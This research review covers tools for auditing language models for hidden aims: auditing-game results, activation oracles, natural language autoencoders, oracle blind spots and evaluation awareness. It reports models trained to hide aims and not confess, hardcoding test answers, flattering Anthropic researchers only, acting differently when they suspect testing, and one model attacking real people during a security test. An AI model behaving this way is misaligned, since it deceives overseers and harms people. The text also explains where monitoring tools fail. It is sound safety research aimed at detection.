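Testing auditing tools on a single planted aim can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour, training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and two methods to train the models not to confess. Combining these produced 56 models. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool.

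| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester of model behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

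An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, so these figures would be lower for an overseer who needed one firm answer.

The three best tools used only text. Tools that used activations helped most on the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and given the stronger training, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

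The individual cases are more direct evidence of whether reading the parts reveals the objective. In one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder that pointed to features for AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in words. Here, knowing the topic was enough for the agent to ask the right questions.

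Another model wrote programs that passed their tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, which were part of the behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A third behaviour was giving researchers from Anthropic, and no one else, only positive feedback. No activation tool helped the agent find this behaviour. Making the model write the user's turn helped because it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the condition that triggered the praise.

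### Readers that answer in words

A probe can detect only the property that researchers trained it on. Activation oracles accept any question, so an auditor could in principle ask one what a model is trying to do. These oracles come from a method called LatentQA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that LatentQA's developers had a language model write prompts designed to put a particular attribute, such as a persona or goal, into a model's activations. The language model also wrote questions and answers about that attribute, and the developers then trained another model to answer the questions from the activations.

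Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, such as what tone the assistant should take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive
- predictions of the words just before or after the point where the researchers took the activations

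The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its own prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations to it at those placeholders. If *h* is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and *v* is the one to be read, the result is

*h′* = *h* + |*h*| *v* / |*v*|

where |*h*| is the length of *h*. This gives every added vector the same length as the activation it joins, whatever its source.

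Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with hidden information. Twenty of these models were trained to give clues to a secret word without ever outputting it. An oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. When a model received a hidden constraint in coded form, an oracle was right about the constraint 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

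An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the text behind the activations and answering from that text. To test this, the researchers trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. When asked for the person's favourite food or sport, oracles for three open models averaged about 14% accuracy, compared with 5% for an untrained model. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The answers were not in the prompt, so the oracles read information from the models' weights. They did not do so reliably enough for an auditor to act on one answer.

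Activation oracles also tend to answer even when they have no grounds to. Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A more recent method, used in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), feeds activations from every layer into the oracle at once. This could help because different models represent a task in different layers.

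### Training a reader without answers

Supervised training requires researchers to know what an activation contains, which they don't when the model has a hidden aim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require this knowledge. One copy of the model turns an activation *h* into a written explanation *z*, and a second copy turns *z* back into an activation *ĥ*. The researchers train both copies to reduce the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, reasoning that an explanation must contain much of the activation's information if it allows a good reconstruction.

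They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average |*h* − *h̄*|²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. A part with no human name could be in the remainder, though so could a great deal of unimportant detail. It could also be in the text without being legible, since nothing in the distance measure requires *z* to use words in their ordinary sense. The researchers keep the explanations readable by first training the first copy on ordinary summaries and then penalising it for drifting too far.

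The explanations are sometimes false. For a couplet about a rabbit, one included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. But the researchers could use the explanation to change the model's plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited it to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The model then finished the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time.

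Anthropic tried the method on the model from the auditing game, using an AI agent as the auditor. The agent had no access to the data that had given the model its aim. It found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3% with other interpretability tools. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at 12% would give a 72% chance of finding the motive at least once. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten answers was right, and in a real audit nobody could confirm it.

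### Testing a reader on new combinations

None of these results shows whether a reader can identify an unfamiliar aim made of familiar parts. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on new kinds of questions and on models with new training. Those tests are demanding in other ways, but they did not hold out particular combinations of operation and argument.

Such a test would be easy to set up with four operations and five arguments, which make 20 tasks. Researchers could train an oracle on 12 of them, so that each operation appears with three arguments, and then ask it what the model is about to do in the other eight. An oracle that named the whole task correctly 90% of the time on the first 12 and 30% of the time on the rest would have learned mostly specific combinations rather than their separate parts. If it kept answering with a training task that shared one part with the right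 answer, an auditor should expect it to report an unfamiliar aim as one from its training.

Several shortcuts could inflate the score. An oracle could recover the words "delete" and "draft" from the activations, so some prompts should convey the task only through examples. It could also decode only the operation and fill in a likely argument, since people delete drafts more often than contracts. The withheld tasks should therefore include unlikely combinations. To test binding, researchers would need pairs of instructions such as "archive the report and delete the draft" and "delete the report and archive the draft". An oracle that recovered the operations and arguments but not which went together would be right half the time.

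In an auditing test, the combinations would have to be the model's aims rather than its instructions. Researchers could train eight models, each to have one of the withheld aims, and then question the oracle about their activations on prompts unrelated to those aims. If the oracle failed to identify a model's aim, researchers would not know whether that model lacked reusable parts or the oracle had failed to detect them.

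### When a reader can't name what it contains

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that the oracle itself can be at fault. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on these models' activations. An oracle trained on a "leaf" model became worse at reading "leaf", although they had expected it to specialize in that word. The table gives the results for models trained only on the word game.

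| Model whose activations the oracle learned from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| One with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| One with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

When a model held both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and oracles trained on "moon" did the reverse. The blind spot therefore depended on which word the oracle was trained on. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse instead of giving clues, which were harder for every oracle to read.

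The oracle still represented the word internally. A linear probe on its late layers could identify the word far more often than chance, although the oracle often gave it a low probability as an answer. Undoing the oracle's training in a band of middle layers restored the word's probability more than undoing it elsewhere did. However, Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their probes on the secret-keeping models may have recognised the individual model rather than the word, because examples from the same model appeared in both training and test data. The probes on the oracle could have the same problem. The layer experiment doesn't depend on the probes, and it also supports the conclusion that the oracle retained the word.

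A plausible explanation is that the secret left a trace in all the activations the oracle was trained on, whatever the right answer was. A constant signal doesn't help the oracle choose between answers, so training would teach the oracle to ignore it. If that is right, the problem is worse for standing aims than for secret words, because a standing aim might leave the same trace in every activation of the audited model.

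Natural language autoencoders could have a similar blind spot. Suppose an aim adds the same vector *c* to every activation. The second copy ends with a learned formula that includes a constant, so it can supply *c* regardless of the explanation. *c* also doesn't count toward the score, because it is part of the mean. Mentioning the aim in the first copy's explanation would therefore add almost nothing to the score. The successes in the auditing game show that a planted motive can still be visible, presumably because it affected some inputs more than others.

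An auditor could train the reader on an earlier version of the model, as in the first row of the table. But an aim that arose early in training would already be in that version.

### Planted aims and aims that arise in training

All of these success rates depend on how researchers planted the aim. Szablewski and colleagues measured this effect by using seven training methods to give small models three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that each habit showed about equally often regardless of method. Activation oracles still did far better on some versions than on others. One of the methods that made the habits hardest to read was also the most realistic, because it worked the habit into the pairs of better and worse responses used in the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards.

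Habits were even harder to find when a model had learned them from another model. The researchers had each trained model write ordinary responses, then trained a different model on them. Oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of cases for the original models and 16.3% for the models trained on their responses. The second figure was 5.6% when the original model had learned its habit from pairs of better and worse responses. Tools also did better when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the habit, but many real models have no such version.

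This suggests that success on planted aims overstates what auditors could do with natural ones, but planting an aim can also make it harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. They reanalysed 19 models from Szablewski's collection and found that the logit lens recovered a habit more easily from models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. With so few models, each with about a billion weights, the correlation may partly reflect differences between training methods. Still, a tool's failure on a damaged model organism is weak evidence that it would fail on an undamaged one.

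A little evidence comes from faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations which suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to the cause, which was faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. However, the researchers could already see the symptom and knew which transcripts to look at. They would have had neither advantage if they were looking for an aim that had not yet shown in the model's behavior.

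Developers already rely on this kind of inference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company. One of the four claims supporting this conclusion draws on experience with deliberately adversarial training, and on its own that claim supports only "somewhat unlikely".

### When the model suspects a test

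An audit also assumes that the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and the aim could then be inactive during the audit. Suppose an aim would affect 20% of ordinary prompts. If the model has no suspicion, the chance that none of 50 prompts reveals the aim is about 1 in 70,000, so 50 negative results would practically rule it out. If suspicion reduces the rate to 1%, the chance is 61%, and the same results are very weak evidence against the aim.

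Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested, which is a reason to look for signs of suspicion in their activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, presenting the options in both orders in case the oracle favours the later one. Anthropic found signs of unspoken suspicion in explanations of Claude's activations on 26% of problems in a common coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations.

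Detecting that a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how the suspicion affected its behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs of test awareness that the reviewers connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor could measure the effect by weakening the representation of being tested and running the same prompts again, though the intervention might also change other things.

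A model's suspicion that its situation isn't real can also make its bad behaviour harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats working out afterwards what happened in an incident as part of oversight, and mentions an incident in the institute's own testing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines that incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through software they relied on. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

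Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The advice makes sense because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are. Its good behaviour therefore reveals little about those aims, but if it behaves badly despite the suspicion, that still needs an explanation.
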